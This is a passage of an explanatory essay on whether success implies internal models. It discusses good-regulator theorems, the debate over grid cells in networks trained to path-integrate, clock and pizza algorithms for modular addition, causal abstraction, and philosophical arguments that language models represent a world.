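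Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, return to Conant and Ashby's question and accept that beliefs depend partly on the observer. In their setting, an agent and its environment affect each other step by step, without randomness, and an observer decides which combinations of their states are good. The agent is a good regulator if there is a set of good combinations that the two never leave once they are in it. Virgo and colleagues prove that an observer can interpret a good regulator's internal states as beliefs about the environment, which the agent updates as it receives sensory input. Each belief is a set of possibilities, without probabilities.

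For example, suppose a room warms by one degree per step while the heater is on and cools by one degree while it is off. A thermostat turns the heater on at 20°C or below and off at 22°C or above. The heater is on at 20°C and 21°C as the room warms, and off at 22°C and 21°C as it cools. An observer can therefore interpret "on" as the belief that the room is at 20°C or 21°C, and "off" as the belief that it is at 21°C or 22°C, and the thermostat's beliefs will always be true.

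Another observer might count anything from 19°C to 25°C as good and start from the largest set of combinations that stays within those limits. For this observer, "on" is the belief that the room is between 19°C and 24°C, and "off" is the belief that it is between 20°C and 25°C. These beliefs are vaguer, although the thermostat is the same. Virgo and colleagues accept this and say the beliefs belong to the observer as much as to the agent.

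Their theorem also applies to the groundskeeper who never opens the roof. His one state corresponds to the belief that the weather could be anything, which is true but useless. Virgo and colleagues use trivial models like this to explain why researchers in Artificial Life, who study simple lifelike systems, have found so many agents that do their tasks with no apparent model. Because trivial models are allowed, the theorem needs almost no assumptions beyond the definition of regulation. But since it applies to both the thermostat and the groundskeeper, we can't use it to tell which has any information about its surroundings.

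## From navigation to grid cells

An animal that has to get home in the dark needs some estimate of its own position, whereas a thermostat can keep a room warm without one. Neuroscientists discovered grid cells, which are involved in this estimate, more than a decade before anyone reported similar units in a network trained to track its position. Some researchers then took the networks as evidence that the need to track position explains why the brain has such cells.

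### Grid cells and path integration

Path integration means estimating one's position from one's own movements. Someone who walks 3 metres east and then 4 metres north in the dark can work out that she is 5 metres from where she started.

In 2005, researchers reported that some cells in rats' medial entorhinal cortex, called grid cells, each fire at many places that form a triangular lattice (also called hexagonal) across the floor. Each firing place has six nearest neighbours at equal distances. Grid cells come in groups called modules. Within a module, all the lattices have the same spacing and orientation but are shifted relative to one another, and each module has its own spacing. The nearby hippocampus contains place cells, which fire at just one place or a few.

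*If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* (Dorrell and Whittington, 2026) explains why such a code would suit path integration. Suppose an animal lives in a corridor with 60 positions. With one place cell for each position, it needs 60 cells. It could instead have three modules, whose cells fire at every third, fourth and fifth position respectively. That takes only 3 + 4 + 5 = 12 cells, and each of the 60 positions still has its own combination of active cells. Updating is also easy, because a step forward shifts the activity in each module to the next cell, wherever the animal is. An adding network could use remainders in the same way. If the cells fired at scattered places, the combinations could still identify every position, but the animal would have to learn separately what a step does to each combination.

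So a grid code is good for path integration. A stronger claim that became popular around 2018 is that networks trained to path-integrate develop grid-like units by themselves, so the task explains the grid code in brains, or even requires it.

### Three founding results

In *Emergence of grid-like representations by training recurrent neural networks*, Cueva and Wei (2018) trained a recurrent network of 100 units to output a simulated animal's x and y coordinates from its speed and direction at each step. They plotted each unit's average activity at every location and judged the patterns by eye. Some units had several firing fields on a regular lattice, while others responded to walls or in bands. In a square arena the lattices were rectangular, unlike those of real grid cells. The lattices also depended on noise added inside the network and on a penalty on activity, which represented the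 energy that neural activity uses. No grid-like units appeared without the penalty.

Andrea Banino and colleagues used a more complicated network in the same year. An LSTM fed into another layer, which had to reproduce the activity of simulated place cells. The grid-like units were in that layer, where dropout switched off a random half of the units at each training step. They measured how grid-like a unit was with a grid score, which is high if the unit's map matches itself when rotated by 60 degrees but not by 30 or 90. They wrote that grid-like representations "emerge in a generic network trained to path integrate".

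Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2019), in *A unified theory for the origin of grid cells*, noted that earlier models hinted that grids might be "an inevitable consequence of solving a spatial navigation task", but that nobody could say when they would appear or in what shape. They compared an LSTM like Banino's, a simpler recurrent network, and a single-layer network that received place-cell activity directly and did no path integration. In all three, the pattern depended on the simulated place cells:

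- If each place cell's activity was a broad bump, the units learned square grids.
- If each bump had a surround, a ring in which activity fell below its resting level, the units learned irregular patterns.
- If the bumps had surrounds and the units could not have negative activity, the units learned regular hexagonal grids.

Sorscher and colleagues later found that the units in Banino's network scored no higher than smoothed random noise. Their paper, *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells* (2023), also reports that the network stopped tracking position when the animal walked out of its training arena.

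### Where the hexagons come from

The 2019 theory explains these patterns using only the last step, in which the network converts its units' activity into place cell activity. According to the theory, the patterns of activity across the floor that best rebuild the targets are mixtures of waves. For broad bumps, the longest waves are best. In a square room these run parallel to the walls, and two sets of them at right angles make a square grid. For bumps with surrounds, the best waves have one particular shorter length but can run in any direction, so they combine into a jumble.

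Preventing units from having negative activity favours three sets of waves at 60 degrees to one another, which together make a hexagonal lattice. Adding up the waves helps show why. If each wave ranges from −1 to 1, two waves at right angles add up to a pattern that ranges from −2 to 2. Three waves at 60 degrees can be lined up so that their sum reaches 3 where the crests meet but never falls below −1.5. The hexagonal pattern's troughs are only half as deep as its peaks are high, so a unit that can't go below zero loses less of it than of the two-wave pattern.

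In this explanation, the hexagons come from the targets and the constraint that activity cannot be negative, and movement plays no role. This is why the single-layer network produced them without path integration.

### Eleven thousand networks

In *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022) asked how often a network trained to path-integrate develops grid cells. They trained more than 11,000 networks, varying the architecture, the training method, the target and many smaller settings. The simulated arena was 2.2 metres square, and a network passed if its position error was below 10 centimetres. Their test for grid cells was lenient, since a network counted if even one unit had a high enough grid score.

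Nearly 90% of the networks learned the task, but only about 10% of those had any grid-like units, according to the McGovern Institute's *Study urges caution when comparing neural networks to the brain* (2022). Even 10% is probably an overestimate, because Schaeffer and colleagues concentrated on settings close to those that had worked in earlier papers.

The training target mattered most. Networks trained to output x and y coordinates, or a distance and an angle, didn't develop grid cells, and neither did networks whose place cells were plain bumps. Grids appeared when the place cells had a particular kind of surround, which Schaeffer and colleagues call a difference of softmaxes. The earlier papers had described a slightly different formula, a difference of two bell curves of equal height, but their code used softmaxes. When Schaeffer and colleagues trained networks on the published formula,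 they got no grids. With bell curves of unequal height, only one run in 1,086 did better than the softmax networks, and two reruns with the same settings but different random starting values did poorly.

Real place cells vary in size, and many fire in several places. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave the simulated place cells these features, the networks tracked position as accurately as before, but the grid cells disappeared. Even the networks that had grid cells nearly always had a single module, whereas a rodent has several. The module's grid spacing depended on the width the researchers had chosen for the place cells' firing fields, so it couldn't serve as a prediction about brains.

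### The reply

In the same month, Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2022), in *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators*, answered that all this agreed with their theory, since grid cells appear robustly when the theory predicts them and fail to appear when it predicts they won't. Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators*, replied that this confirmed their main point. They said they had never objected to fine-tuning as such, only to how the earlier papers had chosen unlikely targets that lead to grids and then presented the grids as a natural result of path integration.

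The two sides agree on more than the second title suggests. The 2022 reply accepts that many successful path integrators won't have grid cells. The summary of the 2023 paper by Sorscher and colleagues calls nonnegative activity and targets with surrounds essential, although one of its highlights mentions only path integration and nonnegative activity. Schaeffer and colleagues reproduced the hexagonal grids with the softmax targets and confirmed that no lattices appear outside the range of settings the theory allows.

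The two groups still disagree about how reliably grids appear within that range. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, the reply showed that grids persist despite changes in place-cell width, but only between 11 and 13 centimetres. Between 8 and 20 centimetres, grids appeared at some widths but not others, even in networks as large as those in the reply. Sorscher and colleagues had also released code that produced lattices from plain bumps. These lattices were square and vanished when Schaeffer and colleagues removed the dropout, although the network tracked position just as well without it.

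Schaeffer and colleagues were right about the narrow question of whether path integration produces grid cells. But a theory that correctly predicts when a pattern won't appear has passed a real test, even if the theory is more about the training targets than the task.

### What the networks support

The debate has run together three claims of very different strength:

1. Path integration requires a grid code.
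2. Path integration favours a grid code in systems that meet certain further constraints.
3. Some systems that path-integrate have a grid code.

Networks with grid cells have existed since at least 2019, but their existence explains nothing by itself. Path integration doesn't require grid cells, because thousands of networks in the 2022 experiments did the task without them. This is the uniqueness objection with an unusually large number of actual alternatives. One might reply that a rat, unlike an arbitrary network, has to make do with noisy cells and limited energy. That's reasonable, but it replaces the claim of necessity with a more modest claim about constraints, which have to be ones that rats actually face. The surround is the weak point here, since Dorrell and Whittington say that nobody has observed place cells with one.

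A proof can support the claim about constraints. Papadimitriou (2016), in *On the optimality of grid cells*, proves that when an animal moves along a line and its cells are subject to random noise, the cells detect small movements best if each one's activity follows almost a sine wave, with evenly spaced peaks. He needs further assumptions to get a grid-like pattern in two dimensions. If evolution has optimised the detection of small movements in these conditions, we should expect something like a grid. An animal with a different code could still path-integrate, but with less sensitivity.

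Guest and Martin (2023), in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, help to show how people move from the weakest claim to a stronger one. They write out in logical form an argument they find throughout computational neuroscience: if a model's behaviour or activity correlates with that of humans, the model does what humans do; this model's behaviour or activity correlates with that of humans; therefore this model does what humans do. The argument is valid, but Guest and Martin think nobody really believes the first premise. Anyone who did would also have to accept that a model that doesn't do what humans do won't correlate with them. An image classifier may call a panda a gibbon after a change to the picture that no person can see, so it doesn't do what humans do. Researchers then try to improve the model rather than conclude that it doesn't correlate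 with humans.

Researchers believe that a model that works as the brain does should fit the data. But to conclude from this premise and a good fit that the model works as the brain does is to affirm the consequent. For grid cells, the plausible premise is that if the brain has them because it needs to path-integrate, a suitable network trained to path-integrate should develop them too. Some networks do, but they might have developed them for another reason. The training targets could be that reason, since the single-layer network of 2019 developed grids from the same targets without path-integrating.

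The valid way to use such a premise is to look for networks that learn the task without developing a grid code. If the task were enough to produce the code, networks that learn it should have the code. About nine in ten of the successful networks didn't, so the task isn't enough.

A close fit to brain recordings doesn't justify the inference either. One earlier paper reported that path-integrating networks could predict activity in a mouse's entorhinal cortex almost as well as recordings from other mice could. Schaeffer and colleagues found this puzzling, because networks of that kind have few grid cells and only one module. They suggest that some networks may score well because their activity is more varied, which makes the recordings easier to fit statistically. Networks with more varied activity did score higher, though they caution that this isn't strong evidence yet.

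Kenneth Harris, a neuroscientist who was not involved in the study, told the McGovern Institute that training a network and then checking its prediction against the brain is informative whether or not the prediction holds. Networks have so many adjustable features that reproducing a known result is less surprising, and everyone who trained these networks already knew what a grid cell looked like.

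### Which constraints produce a grid code

Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete ended their 2022 paper by guessing which conditions would be enough to produce grid cells, including nonnegative activity, a code that updates in the same way everywhere, capacity for an enormous number of positions, and built-in error correction. In 2023, the three researchers and their collaborators trained networks with similar constraints and got several modules of grid cells. Dorrell and Whittington describe this result, and also obtained several modules themselves through mathematical analysis and direct optimisation.

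They search for the best possible set of activity patterns instead of training a network on a task. Activity can't be negative, and its overall strength is fixed. They then vary whether the code has to support path integration and how they score its accuracy. A linear score keeps rewarding a code for further separating positions that are already easy to tell apart, while a nonlinear score rewards it only for separating positions that are still easy to confuse. The table shows the best code when there are few neurons.

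| | Linear score | Nonlinear score |
|---|---|---|
| No path integration | Place cells | Cells with several scattered firing fields |
| Path integration | One module of grid cells | Several modules of grid cells |

This gives path integration a more definite role than the 2022 dispute did. Targets with surrounds can produce hexagonal lattices without path integration, but those lattices fall into two groups rotated 30 degrees from each other, unlike the lattices in brains. Adding path integration aligns them. Aligned grids are an inefficient way to record position alone, because all the cells in a module fail to distinguish the same places. The shared alignment helps only when the code has to be updated with each movement.

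However, the table shows that place cells are best in all four cases when there are more neurons than positions to distinguish. So even an ideal path integrator needs grid cells only when neurons are scarce. Dorrell and Whittington conclude that theorists largely agree on a combination of path integration, accurate nonlinear coding and biological limits, but that the exact set of necessary constraints is still unclear. They thank both Sorscher and Schaeffer for reading drafts.

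Other recent models reach grid cells by different routes. *A simple model of co-emergence of grid and place fields* (2026) trains a network to predict what the animal will sense next from distorted earlier observations and signals about its movement. Each unit either only excites or only inhibits other units, as is roughly true of real neurons. Grid cells and place cells then develop together in one network, though in some settings place cells dominate. This supports another point from the 2022 paper, that different objectives can lead to the same code, so finding the code doesn't tell us the objective. *REMI* (2025) presents a model of how animals plan routes. The model's grid cells are partly trained to behave as grid cells, and the paper acknowledges that this isn't fully unsupervised emergence. These grid cells can help explain planning, but they aren't evidence of where grid cells come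 from.

### Do the networks use their grid cells?

A network might have grid cells and still use something else for path integration. According to Dorrell and Whittington, two studies found this in recurrent networks of the usual kind, where units that respond in bands do the path integration and the network can manage it without its grid units. In a 2025 analysis, Tianhao Chu and colleagues explain that the network splits movement across the floor into movement along two directions and tracks each with its own band-like units. It then builds the grid units from these, because having grid units helps it match its training targets.

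In animals, by contrast, evidence suggests that path integration depends on grid cells. When researchers removed a type of receptor from the region around the entorhinal cortex in mice, grid cells lost their regular firing patterns, other spatial cells kept their patterns, and the mice became worse at path integration. Dorrell and Whittington call the behavioural evidence specific and strong. Sorscher and colleagues were more cautious in 2023 because it is hard to disturb grid cells without disturbing neighbouring cells.

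If both findings hold, the mouse and the network do the same task and have similar-looking cells, but only the mouse relies on those cells to track its position. The network's grid units may still help produce the place-cell activity it was trained to output, so they could count as representing position for that purpose, but they don't explain how the network navigates.

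## Modular addition: equal success by different computations

Neuroscientists can record only some of the cells in a mouse's brain, which makes it hard to establish what its grid cells do. Modular addition is a small enough task that researchers can test a network on every possible input and examine every number inside it. Even so, they have found networks that do the task equally well in apparently different ways, and they disagree about how different those ways are.

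Modular addition is the arithmetic of a clock. On a 12-hour clock, 8 + 9 is 5, because we subtract 12 whenever the total reaches 12, so 12 itself counts as 0. The experiments use larger clocks, often with 59 hours, which gives 3,481 possible sums. A network could memorise all of these, whereas ten-digit addition has too many sums to memorise, so the success premise here has to be about sums that the researchers left out of training.

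### Adding by rotation

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) found that small transformers trained on this task turn addition into rotation around a circle. On a 12-hour clock, for example, each hour is 30°, so 8 is at 240° and 9 is at 270°. The angles add up to 510°, which is a full turn plus 150°, or 5 o'clock.

A network can store an angle as two numbers, its cosine and its sine. That makes 8 the vector (−0.5, −0.87) and 9 the vector (0, −1). Two formulas from school trigonometry then give the vector for the sum:

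- cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y
- sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

The result is (−0.87, 0.5), the point at 150°. The network scores each possible answer by the cosine of its angle from that point, so 5 scores 1, while 4 and 6 score 0.87.

Both formulas multiply a number from one input by a number from the other. An ordinary layer can't do this directly, because it only multiplies activations by fixed weights. A transformer can do it with attention, which determines how much information each position takes from the others.

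Nanda and colleagues tested their account by examining the weights and activations and by removing selected waves from the network's calculation. They were studying grokking, in which a network memorises its training sums and only much later starts to get new ones right. The rotation mechanism developed gradually before the sudden improvement, which came as the network lost its memorised sums. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) explains that the memorised solution is more complex, so a training penalty on large weights works against it. The same network went from memorisation to rotation, so a perfect score on the training sums was compatible with either.

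### Adding by averaging

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) called the rotation method the clock and asked what a transformer does if its attention can't multiply. They compared a standard one-layer transformer with one whose attention was fixed to weight both inputs equally. Both networks learned the task perfectly and arranged the numbers in circles. But fixed attention can only pass on the average of the two input vectors.

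The average of the vectors for 8 and 9 is (−0.25, −0.93), which points to 255°, halfway between them. Doubling that angle gives 510°, or 150°, so the answer is again 5. The doubling matters because 2 + 3 is also 5, but the average for 2 and 3 points in the opposite direction, to 75°, which also doubles to 150°. The averages for all pairs with the same answer lie on one line through the centre. The regions closest to these lines divide the disc into slices, so Zhong and colleagues called this method the pizza.

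The network can approximately double an angle by using absolute values, which are easy to build from a layer that replaces negative numbers with zero. If the average is (x, y), one simple version calculates |x| − |y| and (|x + y| − |x − y|)/√2. For 8 and 9 this gives (−0.68, 0.35), which points to about 153°, close enough to 150° to pick out 5. The trained networks used a more complicated version of this method.

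Unlike the clock, the pizza has trouble with two numbers that are 6 hours apart, because their vectors cancel. The vectors average to (0, 0) for both 2 + 8 and 3 + 9, so the average doesn't distinguish the answers, 10 and 0. A second circle, on which the numbers go round twice as fast, solves the problem. On this circle, 2 and 8 are both at 120°, and the opposite direction, 300°, is the position of 10 on the original clock. The numbers 3 and 9 are both at 180°, and the opposite direction, 0°, is the position of 0.

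No two numbers are exactly opposite on a 59-hour clock, but in the worst cases the average of their vectors is only about 3% as long as the originals. Zhong and colleagues' pizza network had three main circles, each with a different ordering of the numbers, so two numbers almost opposite on one circle were usually closer together on another. It also had three double-speed companion circles. Its accuracy was 32.8% with only one main circle left in place, 91.4% with all three main circles, and 100% with all six circles.

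### Telling the two apart

The two methods give the same answers but assign different scores to the correct answer. The clock's score is always the same, whereas the pizza's score depends on the length of the average, which shrinks as the inputs get farther apart. The table shows the scores on a single circle.

| Sum | Hours apart | Clock | Pizza |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 + 9 = 5 | 1 | 1 | 0.97 |
| 1 + 4 = 5 | 3 | 1 | 0.71 |
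| 0 + 5 = 5 | 5 | 1 | 0.26 |
| 2 + 8 = 10 | 6 | 1 | 0 |

Zhong and colleagues measured how much the scores varied among pairs of inputs the same distance apart, on a scale where 0 means the distance fully determines the score. The network with fixed attention got 0.17 and the standard one got 0.85. When they isolated each main circle of the fixed-attention network, the pizza formula accounted for over 99% of the variation in its scores and the clock formula for about 75%.

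"The Clock and the Pizza" also reports how the scores would respond to a slight change in either input's vector. If a network averages the two vectors, the scores respond in the same way whichever one changes, but if it multiplies them, as in the clock, the two effects generally differ. The similarity between the effects was 99% in the network with fixed attention and 33% in the standard one.

They then trained many networks with attention between fixed and standard. Those with weak attention mostly learned the pizza and those with strong attention mostly learned the clock, with a fairly sharp change between the two. In wider networks, this change came at a higher attention strength. As with the two methods for tracking rearrangements, networks could succeed perfectly with either method, but their design and training made one more likely.

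Many networks used neither method in its pure form. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers, and 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers, passed a strict test for circular arrangements. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) describes the circle as a robust regularity across studies of modular addition. But Zhong and colleagues also found networks that arranged numbers along lines or three-dimensional curves, and they left analyzing them for later.

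### One algorithm or two?

Many researchers hope that similar networks trained on similar data will learn similar mechanisms, an idea they call the universality hypothesis. The clock and pizza algorithms looked like a counterexample. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that both are versions of one abstract algorithm, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem.

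On a 12-hour clock, an adder could apply the exact theorem to remainders on division by 3 and by 4, much as in ten-digit addition. This doesn't work on a 59-hour clock, because 59 is prime. According to McCracken and colleagues, the networks do something similar with their circles. Each circle picks out numbers that are close to the correct answer on that circle, rather than numbers with the same remainder.

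The three main circles in Zhong and colleagues' pizza network each have 59 places. Going from one number to the next means moving 17 places on the first circle, 3 on the second and 44 on the third. If the answer is 5, its nearest neighbours are 12 and 57 on the first circle, 25 and 44 on the second, and 1 and 9 on the third. The numbers next to 5 on one circle are farther from it on the other two. With the clock's scoring, the runner-up on a single circle gets 99% of the correct answer's score. If we add the scores from all three circles, the runner-up gets 65%.

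McCracken and colleagues prove that a network can add correctly with few circles. Suppose we choose circles at random and want at least an even chance that the correct answer beats every other by more than a tenth of its own score. By their formula, 4 circles are enough for a 59-hour clock, and 9 are enough for a 59,000-hour clock. The proof doesn't show that a network needs several circles, and McCracken and colleagues mention that networks occasionally succeed with just one.

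They compare the clock and the pizza to two programs that search a graph in the same order but store the list of places to visit differently. On this comparison, Zhong and colleagues can still be right that the two networks calculate their intermediate results in different ways.

A later paper by a team that includes all five of the same researchers makes the stronger claim that the two kinds of transformer also have equivalent representations (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025, *On the geometry and topology of representations*). The team downloaded Zhong and colleagues' example networks and, in each network, examined the first-layer neurons that belong to one circle. In both, two dimensions accounted for more than 99% of the variation, and the points filled a disc, as they would if the network had averaged its inputs. A pure clock would have put all the points on the rim. The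 team concludes that the clock is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice".

A different design, which receives the two vectors side by side, learned a torus, a four-dimensional shape that keeps the two angles separate. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues count the disc as a flattened torus and so place all their networks in one family. But we can read both inputs and their order from the torus, and flattening it into a disc loses the order and puts every pair of exactly opposite inputs at the centre.

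Their evidence that Zhong and colleagues' example isn't a pure clock is convincing, but it is less clear that the two kinds of transformer are equivalent. They compared how similarly each design's networks responded to changes in the two inputs, using a measure that is zero for identical distributions. The two kinds of transformer differed by 0.78, and the most dissimilar designs by 1.35. An appendix also reports that a few neurons in the standard transformers respond partly to the sum of the inputs, which requires some multiplication.

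Whether the networks have "the same representation" depends on what has to match. Both kinds contain enough information to determine the answer, and both combine evidence from several circles. But they may store the intermediate result differently, which an intervention could show. Suppose we reverse the sign of both components of the intermediate vector for 8 + 9. In a pure clock, this moves the vector from 150° to 330° and changes the answer from 5 to 11. In a pure pizza, it moves the vector from 255° to 75°, and the answer is still 5. The two systems therefore represent the sum differently, even if they are similar at a more abstract level.

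Researchers can also miss a structure by describing the network in the wrong terms. Networks that learned modular multiplication seemed to require every available frequency, which suggested a much more complicated method than the one for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this apparent complexity to the order in which earlier analyses arranged the numbers.

We can see why with multiplication modulo 13. Every number from 1 to 12 is a power of 2 if we ignore multiples of 13. For example, 8 is 2³, and 9 is 2⁸, because 2⁸ is 256, which leaves a remainder of 9. To multiply 8 by 9, we add the exponents and get 2¹¹, which leaves a remainder of 7, as does 72. If we arrange the numbers by exponent, multiplication becomes addition on a 12-hour clock. *The Discrete-Log Clock* reports that only a few frequencies stand out once the analysis uses this order.

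### One picture, two networks

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that produce the same picture of a skull. Each network receives a pixel's position and outputs its colour, so the picture shows the network's output for every input it will ever get. The success premise therefore covers every input, as it does for a modular adder tested on every sum.

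The first network came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures by choosing the parents of each new generation. Kumar and colleagues gave a second network the same architecture but random initial weights, then trained it in the usual way to reproduce the first network's picture, and the two pictures look identical.

They then plotted each neuron's activity across the whole picture. In the Picbreeder network, left-right symmetry appears early and persists through the layers, and separate neurons correspond to features such as the eyes and mouth. The trained network has a patchwork of irregular patterns that becomes symmetric only at the output. Kumar and colleagues call this a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because the network handles one regularity, such as the skull's symmetry, in several unconnected pieces, and entangled because things that should be independent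 affect one another.

Changing a single weight reveals the difference. In the Picbreeder network, changing some weights opens the mouth or makes one eye wink, and the picture is still a skull. In the trained network, changing a weight distorts the picture in meaningless ways. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes such networks as equivalent when observed but different under intervention.

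Kumar and colleagues address the possibility that the trained network has an orderly structure that the neuron-by-neuron plots don't show, as happened with modular multiplication. They plot the activations along other directions and change the weights in random directions. The trained network still looks disorderly, and the Picbreeder skull still changes in meaningful ways. Randomly changing the weights is the better reply because it doesn't depend on how anyone describes the neurons. It doesn't rule out every hidden structure, but one that never helps the network keep its skull symmetric would do little to explain the symmetry.

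Kumar and colleagues suggest that the order of learning matters. The ancestors of the Picbreeder skull were symmetric long before they looked like skulls, whereas the other network was trained directly on the finished picture. Kumar and colleagues report the same contrast for two other pictures. But people bred all three pictures and other researchers singled them out as interesting, so they can't establish how common fractured representations are.

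Kumar and colleagues also suspect that large language models are fractured. GPT-3 could add up pencils, pens and erasers, but it got the same sum wrong for chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 gets both right. They point out that GPT-4's success doesn't show that it has a single method for counting. They're right, but GPT-3's mistake is also weak evidence of two methods, since a network with one method might have misread the question about animals.

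### Equal outputs, different geometry

We can prove in simple cases that a network's outputs don't determine the geometry of its activations. Suppose a network with two linear layers has to output its two inputs, x and y, unchanged. The first layer could produce (x, y), or it could produce (100x, y) and have the second layer divide the first number by 100. The outputs are identical for every input. But in the first network, the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) produce activations equally far from those for (0, 0), while in the second, the activations for (1, 0) are 100 times as far away as those for (0, 1). A researcher who compared the two networks by the distances between their activations would find them very different.

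Perfect copying requires the middle layer to preserve both inputs, but it doesn't determine the distances. Training can restrict them further. A penalty on the squares of the weights would rule out the factor of 100, because large weights increase the penalty. It wouldn't rule out a rotation, such as storing (x + y)/√2 and (y − x)/√2, which incurs no larger penalty than storing x and y. The rotation preserves the distances but changes the information that individual neurons carry.

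Networks with nearly equal outputs can differ just as much in how they represent numbers. Suppose one 59-hour clock uses the pizza network's first circle and another uses its second. If both multiply their scores by 2,000 before turning them into probabilities, each gives the correct answer a probability above 99.99%, so their outputs are almost indistinguishable. Yet 5 and 12 are neighbours on the first circle and 128° apart on the second.

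### When every network implements every algorithm

We can learn things from a network's internals that we can't learn from its outputs, but only once we have decided what counts as finding an algorithm there. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) propose that a network implements an algorithm if we can translate its internal states into the algorithm's variables so that changing the network's state and running it has the same result, after translation, as changing the corresponding variable and running the algorithm.

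Their main example is a task with two pairs of objects. The answer is yes if both pairs match or if neither does. One algorithm checks whether each pair matches and then compares the results. Geiger and other colleagues had earlier found this algorithm in a trained network. They couldn't find it by assigning sets of neurons to the algorithm's variables, but they did after rotating the activation space.

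Another algorithm checks the first pair and separately calculates the final answer from all four objects, without checking the second pair as its own step. Whether the second pair matches can still always be worked out from the first check and the answer. For example, if the first pair matches and the answer is yes, the second pair must match too. With a flexible enough translation, the second algorithm therefore implements the first. The interventions become awkward, because forcing the first check to come out negative means replacing part of the mechanism that calculates the answer. Both descriptions are still correct by the definition, and the system is tiny and completely known.

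As Geiger and colleagues report it, Sutter and colleagues proved in 2025 that if we allow any translation at all, a large enough network whose layers lose roughly no information implements every algorithm for the task it solves. A modular adder that meets these conditions would implement the clock, the pizza and any other correct method that fits inside it. This generalizes the worry that a probe does the arithmetic itself. If the activations identify both inputs, a complicated enough translation can do whatever calculation the algorithm requires.

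Geiger and colleagues compare this theorem to Conant and Ashby's and to Richens and Everitt's, because in all three, successful behaviour implies that some internal structure exists, with no restriction on how the structure maps onto the system. If "the network has structure Y" in a transcendental argument means only that Y can be found under some translation, the necessity premise may be true, but the same premise would be equally true of Y's rivals. Allowing only simple translations makes the conclusion more informative about the network, but success no longer guarantees it.

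One common restriction is to allow only linear translations, such as rotations. That would exclude many contrived cases, but it would also have missed the onion representations in small recurrent networks, even though interventions on them worked. Geiger and colleagues don't think one restriction will suit every system. They accept the permissive definition of implementation but deny that every implementation explains much. A good explanation should also predict what the system will do with new inputs or after further training. They cite work by Jing Huang and colleagues, who used only linear translations to find the variables a language model relied on. Finding these variables helped predict how the model would handle variants of a task, such as judging whether a price lies between two numbers when the currency changes.

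Once a modular adder has been tested on every sum, there are no new inputs to try, but we can still predict what it will do when someone alters it. If a pizza network keeps only one circle, it should fail on pairs of inputs that are nearly opposite on that circle, while a clock network's accuracy shouldn't depend on how far apart the inputs are. Zhong and colleagues reduced each of their two networks to one circle. The accuracy of the network with fixed attention fell to zero at particular distances, while the standard network's accuracy was the same at every distance. If we had translated both networks as clocks, we wouldn't have predicted that difference.

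## From fluent language and broad success to a represented world

A researcher can test a modular adder on every sum it could receive, but nobody can list everything people might ask a language model. Arguments from the success of language models therefore tend to start from a vague premise, such as the models' ability to write sensibly on almost any subject. They often draw the large conclusion that the models represent a world.

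That conclusion could mean at least three things. A model might contain states that fit together like the parts of a world, whether or not they match anything outside the model. It might represent the actual world, so that its states can be right or wrong about Paris. Or it might represent the actual world as people do, with the same concepts and the same sense of which things are alike. Each of these could be true without the next, just as the map in a fantasy novel can be coherent without depicting a real place, and a nautical chart can depict a real coast without showing it as a hiker would see it.

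### Language through synthesis

M. Beatrice Fazi, in *A Transcendental Philosophy of Large Language Models* (2025), defends an argument that she first gave in a 2024 essay, *The Computational Search for Unity*. She accepts the description of it as transcendental. It goes roughly like this:

1. Language models produce real language, and not just an imitation of it.
2. Producing language always involves synthesis, which combines representations into unified structures.
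3. Synthesis requires some unity that holds the representations together.
4. A language model has no direct access to the external world, so the whole it builds is not our world.
5. Therefore it constructs "a representational world within", made of its internal representations and their relations.

For Kant, the unity in the third step belongs to a subject who can attach "I think" to each of their thoughts. Fazi attributes it to a structure instead of a self, so a model can have it without being conscious. She doesn't claim that models synthesise as human minds do, and she reserves judgement on whether they understand anything. In one of her examples, a model can connect the English word "sea" with the Italian "mare", although neither word reminds it of childhood summers by the Mediterranean.

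The second step is the necessity premise, and its strength depends on what counts as synthesis. A program could record which words follow which in a library of books and use that record to string words together. It would combine information from many sentences and occasionally produce a good phrase. If this is synthesis, the premise is plausible, but we can infer little from it about what is inside a language model. If synthesis requires more, someone has to show that fluent language is impossible without it.

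Fluency does exclude some alternatives. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine, later called Blockhead, that converses by looking up its replies in a database of all possible conversations. Millière and Buckner point out that language models memorise some passages word for word but also produce text that isn't in their training data, and that their capacity to memorise is limited. We can conclude, as with ten-digit addition, that the model uses regularities that apply to new cases. But thousands of partly connected regularities might produce fluent text without forming anything as unified as a world.

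Shane Denson, in *On the Very Idea of a (Synthetic) Conceptual Scheme* (2025), reads the 2024 essay as making synthesis necessary but not sufficient for representation. If so, a system could synthesise without representing anything. Fazi replies that representation is inseparable from computing, whether the computer manipulates symbols or runs a neural network. That may be true in a broad sense of "representation", but then it would also be true of a pocket calculator, and we wouldn't need to appeal to the model's fluency. For fluency to matter, it would have to show that the model's representations form a coherent whole. Whether they do is an empirical question, and if a model's beliefs about a city seem to change with the wording of the prompt, its representations may be only partly coherent.

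### Who notices a hallucination?

Denson agrees that language models produce real language by synthesis, but he denies that they have a separate world. He relies on a 1974 essay by the philosopher Donald Davidson, who attacked the idea that speakers of very different languages might have incomparable conceptual schemes. Davidson argued that if we couldn't translate anything a creature said, we would have no reason to think it was speaking a language. He also argued that if we can translate most of what it says, we must agree with it about a great deal, and our disagreements make sense only given that agreement.

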